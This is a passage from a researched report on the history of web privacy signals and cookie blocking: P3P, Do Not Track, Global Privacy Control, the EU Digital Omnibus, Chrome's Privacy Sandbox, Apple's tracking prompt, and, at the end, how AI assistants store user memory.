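No law required sites to take part, but Microsoft put pressure on them. Internet Explorer 6, released in 2001, blocked third-party cookies by default if they lacked a short description. Advertising companies therefore needed to supply one, but the browser could not check whether it was true.

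In 2010 Leon, Cranor and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University collected short descriptions from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176 of them. Thousands of sites had copied the same invalid text, which people recommended online as a way around Internet Explorer's cookie blocking. Under the browser's default settings, 98% of the invalid descriptions left cookies unblocked. Google's description began "This is not a P3P policy!" The standard required browsers to ignore codes they did not recognize, so Internet Explorer ignored the sentence and accepted the cookie. When Microsoft complained in 2012, Google replied that it could not comply and still offer modern web features.

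P3P involved no auditors, unlike Dan Jaye's 1997 certificates, so it was cheap for websites to adopt but also easy for them to fake. Chrome and Safari never supported it, Microsoft dropped it in Windows 10, and the W3C declared it obsolete in 2018.

### Do Not Track

With Do Not Track, the browser made the statement instead of the site. It added one line to every request:

```
GET /banner?slot=17 HTTP/1.1
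Host: ads.example
Cookie: id=7f3a91
DNT: 1
```

Firefox introduced the Do Not Track setting in 2011, and other browsers followed. Browsers sent the user's refusal together with the identifying number, as with the Californian consent strings. No law required companies to obey the refusal, and privacy groups and the advertising industry could not agree on what obeying meant. Privacy groups wanted companies to stop collecting browsing records, but the industry offered only to stop using those records to choose advertisements.

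In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, an American industry group, promised that its members would honour the Do Not Track signal if users had turned it on themselves. Mozilla found that spring that fewer than a tenth of desktop Firefox users had done so, so keeping the promise would have cost members little revenue. On 31 May, Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default.

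The Alliance told its members they could ignore signals from that browser. Roy Fielding, an editor of the Do Not Track standard who worked at Adobe, wrote a patch that made Apache, a popular web server, discard them. He argued that the signal meant something only if a person had chosen it. Microsoft answered that Windows showed people the setting during installation and let them change it.

European data protection authorities had used much the same argument two years earlier, against treating browser defaults as consent. But European law already requires consent for tracking, so a default refusal there only restates the rule. In the United States, where companies could generally track people until they objected, Microsoft's default would have opted millions of people out of tracking without any action on their part.

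The Alliance left the W3C's talks in 2013, and Microsoft stopped turning Do Not Track on by default in 2015. The W3C closed the working group in January 2019. Apple removed the setting from Safari that year because sites could use it to help recognize a browser. But in 2023 a Berlin court barred LinkedIn from telling users that it did not respond to Do Not Track, because the GDPR lets people object by automated means to some uses of their data. The consumer federation that had sued Planet49 brought the case.

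### Global Privacy Control

Soltani, whose team had caught sites restoring deleted cookies, helped to launch Global Privacy Control in October 2020, along with other researchers, browser makers and publishers. On the wire it is almost the same as Do Not Track:

```
Sec-GPC: 1
```

Global Privacy Control differs from Do Not Track because its designers tied it to an existing law. The California Consumer Privacy Act gives people a right to stop businesses from selling their data, and regulations from August 2020 require businesses to treat a browser signal as an exercise of that right. Nobody had to negotiate with advertisers over what the signal meant. Advertisers also had little time to weaken the law, because California's legislature passed it in about a week in June 2018 to persuade a property developer to withdraw a stricter ballot initiative.

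California has enforced the rule. The cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million in August 2022 after the state's attorney general found, among other violations, that its website ignored the signal. In September 2025 the state's privacy agency fined the farm supply retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million, partly for the same reason. Colorado, Connecticut and several other states have similar rules. Aziz and Wilson's measurements in California suggest that refusals still often fail to reach advertisers, but a regulator can at least visit a site with the signal on and see whether anything changes.

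Colorado's law says that a browser's opt-out signal must reflect the person's own choice and not a default setting. Brave and DuckDuckGo still send the signal by default, reasoning that people pick those browsers for privacy. Firefox offers it as a setting. Chrome, Edge and Safari had no such setting when California's governor signed the Opt Me Out Act in October 2025.

That act requires companies that make browsers to include a setting that sends an opt-out signal. The setting has to be easy to find and use, but it can be off by default. Browser makers must explain what it does, and they are not liable if a site ignores the signal. These duties begin on 1 January 2027, so the state has had nothing to enforce yet.

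Global Privacy Control would not remove Europe's banners even if every European site obeyed it. It can only signal refusal, which is already the default under European law, and sites show banners to get consent. To remove the banners, a law would have to let browsers send consent as well, or stop sites from asking people who have already refused. California has a version of the second rule. After someone opts out, a business must wait 12 months before asking them to reconsider.

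### Articles 88a and 88b

The European Commission proposed both on 19 November 2025 in the Digital Omnibus, a bill to amend several EU data laws. Article 88a would have moved the rules on cookies that involve personal data from the ePrivacy Directive into the GDPR. Sites could have counted their own visitors and protected their security without consent. They would have had to let people refuse with one click and, after a refusal, wait six months before asking again for the same purpose.

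Article 88b would have required sites to accept and respect an automatic yes-or-no signal once technical standards existed. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that sites would have had 24 months to prepare and the larger browser makers 48 months to add the feature. People could have chosen separately for each site and purpose, in a browser or in the EU's digital identity wallet. The reader of the article on knee surgery could have accepted personalized advertising from the news site and refused it from the shop.

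Media companies did not have to respect the signal. *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) explains that the Commission exempted them because it did not want to endanger journalism's advertising income. The exemption would have left banners on many of the most visited sites, including the news site in the example.

### What opponents and supporters expected

Google commissioned *Gone in one click* (March 2026), a study by Implement Consulting Group. According to PPC Land's summary, the study estimated that a browser-level choice would reduce consent rates by at least 60 to 65% and that European businesses would lose €40–50 billion a year in advertising-driven sales. The study based its estimate of refusals largely on Apple's rule that iPhone apps must ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites.

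noyb calls the figures far-fetched because they treat the signal as a single switch that turns off all advertising, whereas the Commission wanted people to be able to make exceptions. That is a fair objection, although many people would probably set a general refusal and never add an exception. The total has a further weakness. It counts sales that advertisers would lose, and some of those customers would presumably buy from another European business instead.

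The study also cites research in which advertisements matched to the page were 66% less efficient than personalized ones. This is hard to reconcile with the estimate in noyb's earlier report that a publisher earns only about a sixth less from a visitor who refuses tracking. If both are right, advertisers are paying nearly full price for much less effective advertisements.

The predicted fall in consent is awkward for Google whether or not the total is right. If more than half of the people who now agree would refuse when asked once in a neutral place, much of today's consent depends on the banners. But some of the fall could have a more innocent cause, since people may accept tracking from a site they like while refusing it in general.

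Publishers opposed the signal despite being exempt from it. Agence Europe's *European media associations call for changes to consent model* lists the seven associations of broadcasters, newspapers and magazines that issued a joint statement in May 2026 against the two articles. They argued that central consent would give browsers control and keep media companies from presenting their use of data as different from other companies'. Advanced Television's *Media raises concerns on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) quotes their request to delete Article 88b and the six-month wait in Article 88a. noyb replied that the exemption meant media outlets would not be affected, but the exemption covered only the signal, not the wait.

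The French trade body Alliance Digitale (2026) made a similar point in an open letter in June, warning that the signal would strengthen large platforms. The concern is reasonable, because Google and Apple make the most popular browsers, and whoever designs the settings screen can influence users' answers, much as a banner's designer can. But Google paid for a study against the proposal even though it would have gained some of that power. It seems to have expected to lose more from refusals than it would gain from controlling the screen.

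The data protection authorities supported the signal in February 2026, as did a group of academics in June. In September a coalition of 19 civil society organizations, businesses and academics, including the consumer federation BEUC and the digital rights network EDRi, asked the EU to restore it. According to noyb's *Open Letter* (2026), the coalition considers the signal the only part of the bill that would simplify life for consumers, and expects it to save people hundreds of millions of hours a year. *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the coalition wants the signal to bind each company for each purpose. The coalition also points out that EU law does not require banners, though a site that wants to track people still has to ask them in some way.

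### How the Council removed the signal

At first the Council's presidency, which Cyprus held in the first half of 2026, tried to keep the signal. It had already rejected the move to the GDPR in Article 88a, preferring to add the new exceptions to the existing cookie rule. In the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2016/1679* (2026), a note dated 1 June, the presidency described the signal as the only part of the bill meant to bring "concrete simplification gains for users". It asked the member states' ambassadors whether to continue with the signal or wait for an impact assessment, a study of likely effects that the Commission normally provides with a proposal but had not produced for this one.

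The ambassadors met on 8 June. Three days later, in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), the presidency announced that it had deleted the article because of technical difficulties and because governments saw too little evidence of its effects on the economy and human rights. The text of 18 June, which Politico published, drew public attention, but an earlier text had already left out the signal.

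The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital rules)* (2026) collects governments' comments on the deletion. Denmark was "very supportive". Germany also supported it and listed 14 questions for an impact assessment, about half of them on the finances and competitiveness of media, advertising and digital companies. Spain accepted the decision but wanted the Commission to make a new proposal soon, with proper evidence.

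noyb attributes the deletion to lobbying by Google and says that Germany, France and Poland had demanded it. The Council's papers cannot confirm or refute that. They do show that governments applied their demand for evidence unevenly. Spain complained that the Council was adding many new exceptions to the consent requirement without an impact assessment either, and those stayed in. Czechia pointed out that the Commission had prepared an assessment for its 2017 proposal, though it thought technology had changed a good deal since then.

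### Since October 2026

In late September, Germany delayed the Council's agreement by proposing to exempt certain companies, charities and individuals from the GDPR, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026). The ambassadors discussed a compromise on 7 October but did not adopt it, and they agreed on a revised text on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026).

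The agreed text contains neither Article 88a nor Article 88b. It keeps the cookie rule in the ePrivacy Directive and lists six purposes that need no consent. Two repeat the existing exceptions: transmitting a communication and providing a service the user has requested. The other four are security, a site's anonymous count of its own visitors, audience measurement for media services, and measuring advertisements matched only to the page being viewed. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the six purposes and their conditions.

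The last of these also covers cookies that limit how often someone sees such an advertisement, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Advertisers had asked the IETF to allow for that use in 1997. It is covered only if the company builds no profile and uses no data from other sites, so ads.example would still need consent for its number and the news site would still need a banner.

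Users could refuse with one click, and a site would then have to wait four months before asking again. Germany had wanted three months. Because the rule would stay in a directive, governments would have 24 months to put it into national law.

None of this is law yet. Negotiations with the European Parliament can start only after Parliament adopts its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027. Some companies that sell consent tools have written that the final negotiations began by mid-2026. They may have confused this bill with the AI part of the package, which the institutions negotiated separately and has been in force since July.

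The two members leading Parliament's work on the bill disagree about it. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, said at a BEUC event that she would accept no compromises on data protection, while the conservative Aura Salla wants "a real deregulation agenda". They have more than 1,500 amendments to work through. Parliament could restore the signal, but the Council would have to accept it, and a similar disagreement helped to defeat the ePrivacy Regulation. On the Commission's original timetable, a law that took effect at the end of 2027 would apply to sites from the end of 2029 and to browser makers from the end of 2031.

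### Force, defaults and money

| Signal | Did sites have to obey? | Who set the default? | Who stood to lose money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3P | No, but Internet Explorer blocked third-party cookies without a description | Microsoft | Advertising companies with blocked cookies |
| Do Not Track | No | Browser makers, who left it off except for Microsoft | Advertising networks |
| Global Privacy Control | Yes, in California and some other states | Browser makers, some of whom switch it on | Businesses that sell or share data |
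| Article 88b | Yes, except media companies | Users, on a screen that browser makers would design | Advertising companies, advertisers and perhaps publishers |

Legal force made the clearest difference. Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control are technically nearly identical, but companies could ignore the first without penalty and have paid fines for ignoring the second. Germany's government created a legal framework for services that manage people's consent across sites, but decided not to require sites to follow the choices people made through them. Dachwitz reports that the authorities have certified only one such service.

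Advertisers tolerated a signal as long as few people sent it, just as Netscape's customers tolerated a cookie setting that hardly anyone used. This is a reason for caution about California's new law, which will put the setting in every browser but still require people to find it and switch it on.

What each party stood to lose explains who opposed each signal better than it explains which side won. Businesses that sell data also stood to lose from California's rules, but the threat of a ballot initiative had pushed legislators there to act within days. Opponents of Article 88b had more than six months to make their case, and governments could drop the article without giving up anything else they wanted from the bill.

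## What happened when browsers changed the default?

Browser makers can also block third-party cookies themselves. Netscape left its blocking setting off by default, but Apple turned a similar setting on by default in 2003, and Mozilla followed in 2019. Google planned for more than five years to remove third-party cookies from Chrome and then gave up.

### Refusing a cookie, or storing it separately

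In the simplest kind of blocking, the browser exchanges no cookies with servers outside the domain in the address bar, much as RFC 2109 had required. Every request to ads.example then looks like a first visit.

Blocking third-party cookies also breaks things people want, such as a login that works across a company's several domains, so browser makers have softened the rule. Some versions of the rule accept third-party cookies only from companies whose own sites the user has visited. Others block only the companies on a list of known trackers.

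A newer method accepts the cookie but files it under two names, the server's domain and the site in the address bar. Engineers call this partitioning. The cookies from ads.example might then look like this:

| Site in the address bar | Server that set the cookie | Number |
|---|---|---|
| news.example | ads.example | 7f3a91 |
| shop.example | ads.example | c20e58 |

The advertising company can still recognize a reader who returns to the news site. When the same person visits the shop, the company receives a different number and cannot tell from the cookies that both visitors are the same person. This restores the separation Montulli had wanted, while still letting an embedded video player or help chat remember things within each site.

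Chrome partitions a third-party cookie only if the server adds the word "Partitioned" to its Set-Cookie header, while Firefox partitions all third-party cookies. Grib, Verna and colleagues compared the two browsers on thousands of popular sites, after accepting the consent banners, in *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (2026). Third parties set unpartitioned cookies on about 70% of the sites in Chrome. They set cookies on roughly the same share in Firefox, but nearly all of those were partitioned. Trackers apparently treated both browsers alike, and Firefox's partitioning made their cookies much less useful.

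### Safari, and Google's way around it

Safari has blocked most third-party cookies by default since its first version in 2003. Apple had no advertising network to protect, and advertisers had little reason to object to the default because few people used Safari. The iPhone later brought the same default to hundreds of millions of people.

The rule had an exception for companies the user dealt with directly. If someone submitted a form to a third party, Safari accepted that company's cookies. Google's advertisements included an invisible form, which a script submitted without the user touching anything. Safari treated this as a submission by the user and let doubleclick.net set a cookie. Once Safari had one cookie from that domain, it accepted others, including the one Google used for ordinary advertising.

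Jonathan Mayer, then a researcher at Stanford, exposed this in February 2012. Google replied that it had used "known Safari functionality" to provide features that signed-in users had chosen, and that it had not expected this to result in advertising cookies. But Mayer found that the bypass affected all Safari users, including people with no Google account. He identified only four advertising companies using such a technique, which suggests it was not normal practice.

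In August 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million, about four hours of its revenue that year, to settle the FTC's charges. Besides the bypass, the case relied on a Google help page, which had told Safari users that the browser's default "effectively accomplishes the same thing" as opting out of Google's advertising cookies, and on an earlier settlement that barred Google from misleading people about privacy. Without the help page, the FTC would have had a much weaker case, for the same reason it had struggled with websites that made no promises.

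Apple introduced Intelligent Tracking Prevention in Safari in 2017. The feature identifies domains that appear as third parties on many sites and restricts their cookies. The first version still let a company use its cookies across sites for 24 hours after a user visited its site, which benefited Google and Facebook because many people visit them every day. Apple removed that allowance in 2018. Since March 2020, Safari has blocked all third-party cookies by default, unless the user allows an embedded service to use its own.

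### Firefox turned back, then went ahead

A year after exposing Google, Mayer wrote a change to Firefox that copied Safari's rule. Mozilla put it into test versions in early 2013. *Next Steps for the Firefox Cookie Policy*, Mayer's post on Web Policy, reports that testers had confirmed problems on only two websites, one of them outside the million most popular.

That May, Eich, then Mozilla's chief technology officer, held the change back. He worried that it would break some sites and let some trackers through. Under the Safari rule, clicking on an advertisement by accident counted as visiting the advertising company, which could then track that person from then on. Mayer knew of these gaps too. Yahoo, for example, used one domain for both its home page and its advertising, so anyone who read the home page would remain trackable. Mayer wanted to release the rule and improve it later, but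 Eich wanted more data first.

Eich gave a commercial reason in the comments below his post. Firefox had far more desktop users than Safari, and he would not risk breaking Facebook for them. "If we go out of business, you will be asking Google instead," he told one critic. He had also heard that a large minority of Safari users turned all cookies back on when sites stopped working, though he gave no figures.

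Finding only two faulty sites in a test version doesn't prove that a rule is harmless, since testers are few and more technical than most users. But iPhone owners had browsed under nearly the same rule for years, so the delay is hard to justify on technical grounds alone. Eich promised that Mozilla would still turn on a version of the rule by default, which it did six years later.

In June 2019, Firefox began blocking cookies from known trackers for new users, and it extended the blocking to all users in September. It used a list from the company Disconnect. This approach did not block most ordinary services, but it also missed trackers that were not yet listed. Mozilla then built a separate cookie store for each site, offered this as an option in 2021 and made it the default in 2022. By 2019, Safari had shown that a large browser could restrict trackers and keep its users. Firefox had also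 lost many users to Chrome, so privacy gave it a way to stand out.

### Tracking that looks like something else

Blocking third-party cookies works only if the browser can tell who the third parties are. A website can hide one by giving it an address inside its own domain. The news site adds a line to its entry in the domain name system, the internet's address book:

```
metrics.news.example.    CNAME    collect.ads.example.
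```

Requests for metrics.news.example now go to the advertising company's server, but the browser treats that server as part of the news site and its cookies as first-party. The browser may also send it the news site's own cookies, sometimes including those that keep people logged in. *The CNAME of the Game* (Dimova, Acar and colleagues, 2021) found this arrangement on almost 10% of the 10,000 most popular sites, and 95% of the sites that used it leaked other cookies to the tracker. Safari now deletes cookies set this way after seven days.

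An advertising company can also supply a script that runs inside the page, stores a cookie under the news site's domain and sends the cookie's identifying number back to the company. Facebook has offered websites a cookie of this kind since 2018. Both methods give a person a different number on each site, so the company needs something else to link the numbers, such as an email address that the person has entered on each site.

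It can also use a fingerprint. A script collects the browser's screen size, fonts, time zone, graphics hardware and similar details, which together may be rare enough to identify one device. The script stores nothing on the device, so the user has nothing to delete. In 2010, Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, found that 84% of about 470,000 browsers had a unique fingerprint, though his sample was not typical because it came from visitors to a website about fingerprinting. *Hiding in the Crowd* (2018), by Gómez-Boix, Laperdrix and Baudry, found that only a third of two million fingerprints from a popular French site were unique.

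Google wrote in 2019 that fingerprinting "subverts user choice and is wrong". In February 2025, it stopped prohibiting companies that use its advertising products from fingerprinting. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection authority, had called this change irresponsible when Google announced it. Montulli was therefore partly right to warn that advertisers would turn to methods people could not see, but these methods are less dependable than a cookie that works everywhere.

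### Chrome's plan and its replacements

In January 2020 Google announced that Chrome would stop supporting third-party cookies within two years. Google said it aimed to end cross-site tracking in Chrome, including fingerprinting, and to offer advertisers other tools, which it called the Privacy Sandbox, according to the British competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2025).

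Chrome's replacements for third-party cookies moved work from advertising companies' servers into the browser. Suppose the person from the earlier example looks at walking sticks in the shop and leaves. Through a tool called Protected Audience, the shop's advertising partner asks Chrome to remember this interest. When the person later opens the news site, Chrome runs an auction among advertisers and may show an ad for the walking stick. The advertiser can reach the person without learning which sites they read.

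Another tool, Topics, inferred broad interests such as travel from a user's recent browsing. It gave advertisers a few of these interests and occasionally included a random one. Attribution Reporting gave advertisers estimates of how many sales followed their advertisements, with random noise added so that the reports did not reveal individuals.

The CMA opened an investigation in January 2021. AdExchanger's *Google Pulls The Plug On Topics, PAAPI And Other Major Privacy Sandbox* traces it to a complaint from Movement for an Open Web, a group that campaigns against Google's control of web standards. Chrome accounted for around half or more of British page views, and Google sold advertising on its own services and on other companies' sites. The CMA feared that rivals would lose the ability to follow users while Google could still do so using data from services such as Search and YouTube. It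 also feared that Google could design the new auctions to favour itself, and that Chrome users would get little say in how the browser used their data.

In February 2022 Google made legally binding commitments to develop the tools openly, involve the CMA and the ICO, treat rivals' advertising businesses as it treated its own, and limit its use of its own data once the cookies were gone. According to its *Investigation into Google's 'Privacy Sandbox' browser changes*, the CMA accepted the commitments without deciding whether Google had broken the law, and approved ING Bank to monitor some of them.

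| Date | Google | CMA |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Plans to remove the cookies within two years | |
| January 2021 | | Opens its investigation |
| June 2021 | Postpones removal to 2023 | Consults on Google's first offer |
| February 2022 | Makes binding commitments | Accepts them |
| July 2022 | Postpones removal to late 2024 | |
| January 2024 | Switches the cookies off for 1% of users | Gathers test results |
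| April 2024 | Postpones removal to 2025 | |
| July 2024 | Decides to ask users instead | |
| September 2024 | | Finds that competition concerns remain |
| April 2025 | Drops the question too | |
| October 2025 | Retires most of the tools | Releases Google from its commitments |

Under the July 2024 plan, Chrome would have asked everyone whether to keep or restrict third-party cookies. The CMA considered this another way of withdrawing them, since many people would probably choose to restrict them, and began negotiating new commitments with Google. Before they reached an agreement, Google announced on 22 April 2025 that it would not ask users to choose. Chrome's settings would stay as they were, so people could still block the cookies if they looked for the option.

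Two weeks later, Google asked to be released from its commitments. All fifteen respondents to the CMA's consultation objected. They included advertising technology companies, publishers, associations, a consulting firm and a search company. Several pointed out that Google had not promised to keep the cookies and could change its mind again. The CMA (2025) answered in its decision of 17 October that its concerns had depended on a plan Google no longer had, and that it could open a new case if Google revived the plan.

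The respondents wanted supervision to continue mainly because they worried that Google might restrict cookies, network addresses or fingerprinting, rather than to protect users from tracking. One publisher asked whether the CMA could forbid Google from removing third-party cookies at all. Even the 1% of users who had lost the cookies in the test were to get their old settings back.

### What the tests found

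The 1% test made it possible to measure the effects of removing third-party cookies. Google assigned browsers to groups at random. In one group, the cookies worked as usual. In a second, covering 0.75% of traffic, Chrome turned them off and offered the new tools. A third group, covering 0.25%, had neither the cookies nor the new tools. Some companies also used a larger group in which the cookies still worked but testers agreed to ignore them.

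Ten outside testers reported comparable figures for publishers' revenue per advertisement shown. The CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025) gives a median loss of 30% when the new tools replaced cookies, with a range of about 20% to 50%. In its own test, Google found losses of 27% on Ad Manager, its main service for publishers, and 15% on AdSense. Without the tools, those losses would have been about 40% and 18%.

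Publishers also showed fewer advertisements in most of the outside tests, so their total income fell further. Three testers put that loss at 43%, 58% and 74%. Delays may explain some of the loss, since advertisements took 19% to about 200% longer to appear when auctions ran in the browser.

These losses are larger than the one-sixth loss that noyb's figures implied for a visitor who refuses tracking, but the test probably exaggerated them because advertisers could move their spending to the 99% of browsers that still had cookies. If every browser had changed at once, advertisers would have had fewer alternatives. Many companies had also not adopted the tools, and Google was still improving them. The CMA therefore treated the results as a snapshot. Still, the results suggest that fingerprints and disguised cookies had not replaced third-party cookies, because otherwise publishers would have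 lost little.

The results for Google's own services partly supported the CMA's fear. It estimated that Search would lose up to 10% of its revenue and YouTube between 10% and 20%. YouTube's loss fell within the range for other companies, so only Search was clearly better protected than they were.

Advertisers seemed to have less at stake than publishers. In one of the studies the CMA reviewed, advertisements that follow people after they visit a shop produced only 4.4% of advertisers' sales and other results. In *Independence for Whom and from Whom*, an article for the advertising software group Prebid, Koran (2025) stresses that advertisers' spending fell by double digits whether or not the tools were available. That is accurate for Google's platforms, but the tools still reduced the fall by about 10 percentage points.

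### Privacy against competition

Data protection authorities thought removing the cookies would end the easiest way for hundreds of companies to follow people around the web. The ICO said in July 2024 that it was disappointed that Google had dropped the plan. Some privacy advocates also distrusted the replacements, which included Topics. noyb complained to the Austrian authority that Chrome had presented Topics as a privacy feature when it was asking people to let the browser track them. Several studies that Grib and colleagues review found that companies could recognize a person on different sites by collecting that person's topics over time.

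Google's rivals objected that the change would leave one company doing the tracking. In 1997, Merriman of DoubleClick had warned that a ban on third-party cookies would favour the largest websites. Google now owned DoubleClick, and smaller companies were making the same argument against Google. Publishers also worried that they could lose income immediately and would then depend on auctions inside a browser whose maker competed with them for advertisers.

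A regulator could have served both aims by letting Google remove the cookies while stopping it from combining people's data across its own services for advertising. Google's 2022 commitments went some way towards this, but the limits on its use of data would have applied only after Chrome dropped third-party cookies. Google abandoned that plan, so the limits never took effect. Competitors kept their access to users' browsing, and users gained neither protection.

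### How far did the CMA cause this?

The CMA never forbade Google to remove third-party cookies, but it could delay the plan. According to the CMA's *Quantitative testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox technologies* (2023), removal would go ahead in late 2024 only if no competition concerns remained. When Google postponed removal in April 2024, it said the CMA needed time to study the test results. Google then dropped its plan to ask users about the cookies while the CMA was still seeking new commitments. One respondent had heard that Google rejected the CMA's terms. The CMA neither confirmed nor denied this, and said only that any new terms would have concerned the plan Google had dropped.

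Google would have faced other obstacles even without the CMA. The replacement tools became generally available only in 2023, too late for its first deadline. Winaero's *Google turns off key Privacy Sandbox technologies* (2025) attributes the delays to resistance from advertisers and low uptake of the tools. Google was also fighting antitrust cases in American courts. On 17 April 2025, five days before Google dropped the question, a federal judge ruled that it had illegally monopolized parts of the market for advertising technology. The Justice Department was asking another judge to make it sell Chrome. That would have been a bad time for a change that hurt rival advertising companies.

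*Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025), Google's announcement of the retirement, gives low adoption as a reason. Grib and colleagues found few users of the tools even before that announcement. Only 50 of the 265 companies that had registered to use the restricted tools used any part of the Privacy Sandbox in the first week of their study, and use of Protected Audience fell from about 8% of sites to almost none within weeks. But they began measuring in June 2025, two months after Google had confirmed that the cookies would stay. Companies had little reason by then to adopt a replacement, so the figures cannot show whether they would have done so under a firm deadline.

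As with Set-Cookie2, each side waited for the other. Advertising companies waited for Google to remove third-party cookies, while Google and the CMA waited for proof that the tools could replace them. The CMA (2022) had agreed to judge the plan by its effects on privacy, competition, publishers' income and users' control, but third-party cookies did not have to pass any such test to stay.

The CMA's case probably contributed to the outcome but wasn't enough to cause it alone. It prevented Google from acting first and settling the objections later, as Apple had in 2020. But Google's own tests also showed losses for its advertising business, and the commitments did not stop it from asking users under new terms. A company more determined to end tracking could have kept negotiating.

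### Apple's question to iPhone users

Phones are a better test of what happens when a company makes people opt in. Each iPhone had an advertising identifier that every app could read by default, much like the single number that Montulli had rejected for the web. People could switch it off, but had to find the setting. In April 2021 Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency, which requires an app to ask before it tracks someone across other companies' apps and websites. Apple wrote the main question and the two answers, "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow". If the user refuses, the app receives a row of zeros instead of the identifier.

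Most people refused when Apple asked whether an app could track them. In the first weeks, the analytics company Flurry found that about 12% of users worldwide, and about 4% in the United States, allowed tracking. Other companies later reported rates from about a quarter to over 40%. The companies sampled different apps and counted users differently, so the figures are inexact, but all are well below the 65–85% acceptance rates of ordinary cookie banners. Part of the gap comes from wording. Apple's question uses the word "track", while banners usually mention cookies, partners and a better experience. Neither wording is neutral, though Apple at least made refusing as easy as agreeing.

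Meta estimated that Apple's change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022, or roughly 8% of the previous year's revenue. Meta had an interest in blaming Apple, and its revenue grew again in 2023. In *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (2024), Aridor and colleagues found that the click rate on Meta advertisements that relied on purchase data fell by about 37% compared with others. Small online shops that depended on Meta suffered most.

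Some evidence suggests that the change also benefited users. *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (Bian, Pagel and colleagues, 2023) compared American postcodes before and after the change. Where 10% more people used iPhones, complaints of financial fraud fell by about 3% more. iPhone owners differ from other people in many ways, so tracking may not explain the whole difference.

Some developers looked for ways around Apple's tracking rule. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) compared 1,759 apps before and after the rule took effect. The apps contained about as many tracking tools as before, and nine used a shared fingerprint calculated on a Chinese company's server. Apple forbids this, but it cannot use its software to check what happens on another company's server.

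Competition authorities objected to how Apple made the change. In March 2025 the French authority fined Apple €150 million. It accepted the aim of protecting privacy but found the method neither necessary nor proportionate. Apple's consent prompt did not satisfy European consent rules, so other companies had to ask users again with their own banner, while Apple asked only once in its own apps. The authority thought this hurt small publishers most, because they had little data of their own. Italy's authority fined Apple about €98 million in December 2025 for similar reasons, and argued that a single prompt could have protected users just as well.

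French advertising associations asked their country's competition authority to suspend Apple's plan before it took effect, but the authority refused in March 2021. iPhone users therefore had the new default for almost four years before the first fine. Google had promised to satisfy the CMA before changing Chrome, so nearly all Chrome users kept the old default during those years.

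## How does an AI assistant remember, and how far does that resemble a cookie?

AI assistants have the problem that cookies were first meant to solve. The language model that writes an assistant's answers keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the company that runs it has to store what the user said and supply it again. The company stores mostly ordinary sentences about the user.

### A model that keeps nothing

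A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text. Training sets the model's internal numerical values, and answering a question does not change them. The software around the model therefore has to resend the earlier messages in a conversation with each new one. A new conversation has no earlier messages, so the model cannot tell a new customer from one of three years.

Assistant memory is a store outside the model. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, express the usual design as a formula:

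p = [M ‖ q]

M is the set of stored statements about the user, q is the new request, and the bars mean that the software joins the two texts. The model receives only the result, p. If M includes the statement that the user is vegetarian, the model can suggest a recipe without meat. In the simplest version, M contains every stored statement, whatever the request is about. Pulipaka and colleagues report that this version is common.

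The coyote's basket travelled with each request in much the same way. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, also uses the web engineers' term in its help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, which describes Claude without memory as a "stateless chat interface".

An assistant's memory is more a feature of the product than of the model. When Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited five assistants in *FORGETMENOT*, they had to use the ordinary websites because the companies' programming interfaces (APIs) lacked the memory feature.

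### Facts, profiles, searches and files

The simplest kind of memory is a list of separate facts. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in April 2024. ChatGPT wrote entries during conversations, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company's account of how the feature developed, says these entries went stale, so ChatGPT could still suggest restaurants in Singapore after the user had flown home. Google's Gemini also has a list, which users fill in on a settings page or by asking in a chat. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives "Remember that I don't own a car" as an example.

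Claude now sorts its notes into short files by topic and adds to them while the user is chatting. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says that when a user corrects a company's old name in one file, the correction applies to every later conversation.

Software can also write a profile of the user and keep revising it. Since April 2025, a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" has gone through ChatGPT users' past conversations and condensed them. In June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a version that no longer depends on the list of saved facts. The process is supposed to change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. Users see a summary of the profile, and some can switch back to the older list.

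A third method keeps the old conversations and searches them when needed. On Claude's paid plans, a user can ask what they discussed last month, and the software finds matching passages and puts them into the prompt. It shows the search as a step in the conversation and links to the chats it used. The software doesn't need to select in advance which details might matter later, because the full transcript is still there.

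Some agents (assistants that carry out tasks such as sending email) keep their notes in files on the user's device. *Memory as cookies?* (Zhang and Zhu, 2026) gives the example of OpenClaw, whose model can "remember" only what the program has written to disk. If the model runs on a company's servers, the agent still has to send the relevant notes there with each request.

Most products combine several methods. Depending on the plan and country, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved facts, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected services such as Gmail. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version of Microsoft's assistant, uses both saved facts and details inferred from chats. Microsoft keeps them in a hidden folder of the employee's mailbox, where the employer's administrators can search, export and delete them. These memories stay even if the employer has set chats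 to disappear after three months.

### An illness in March, a letter in June

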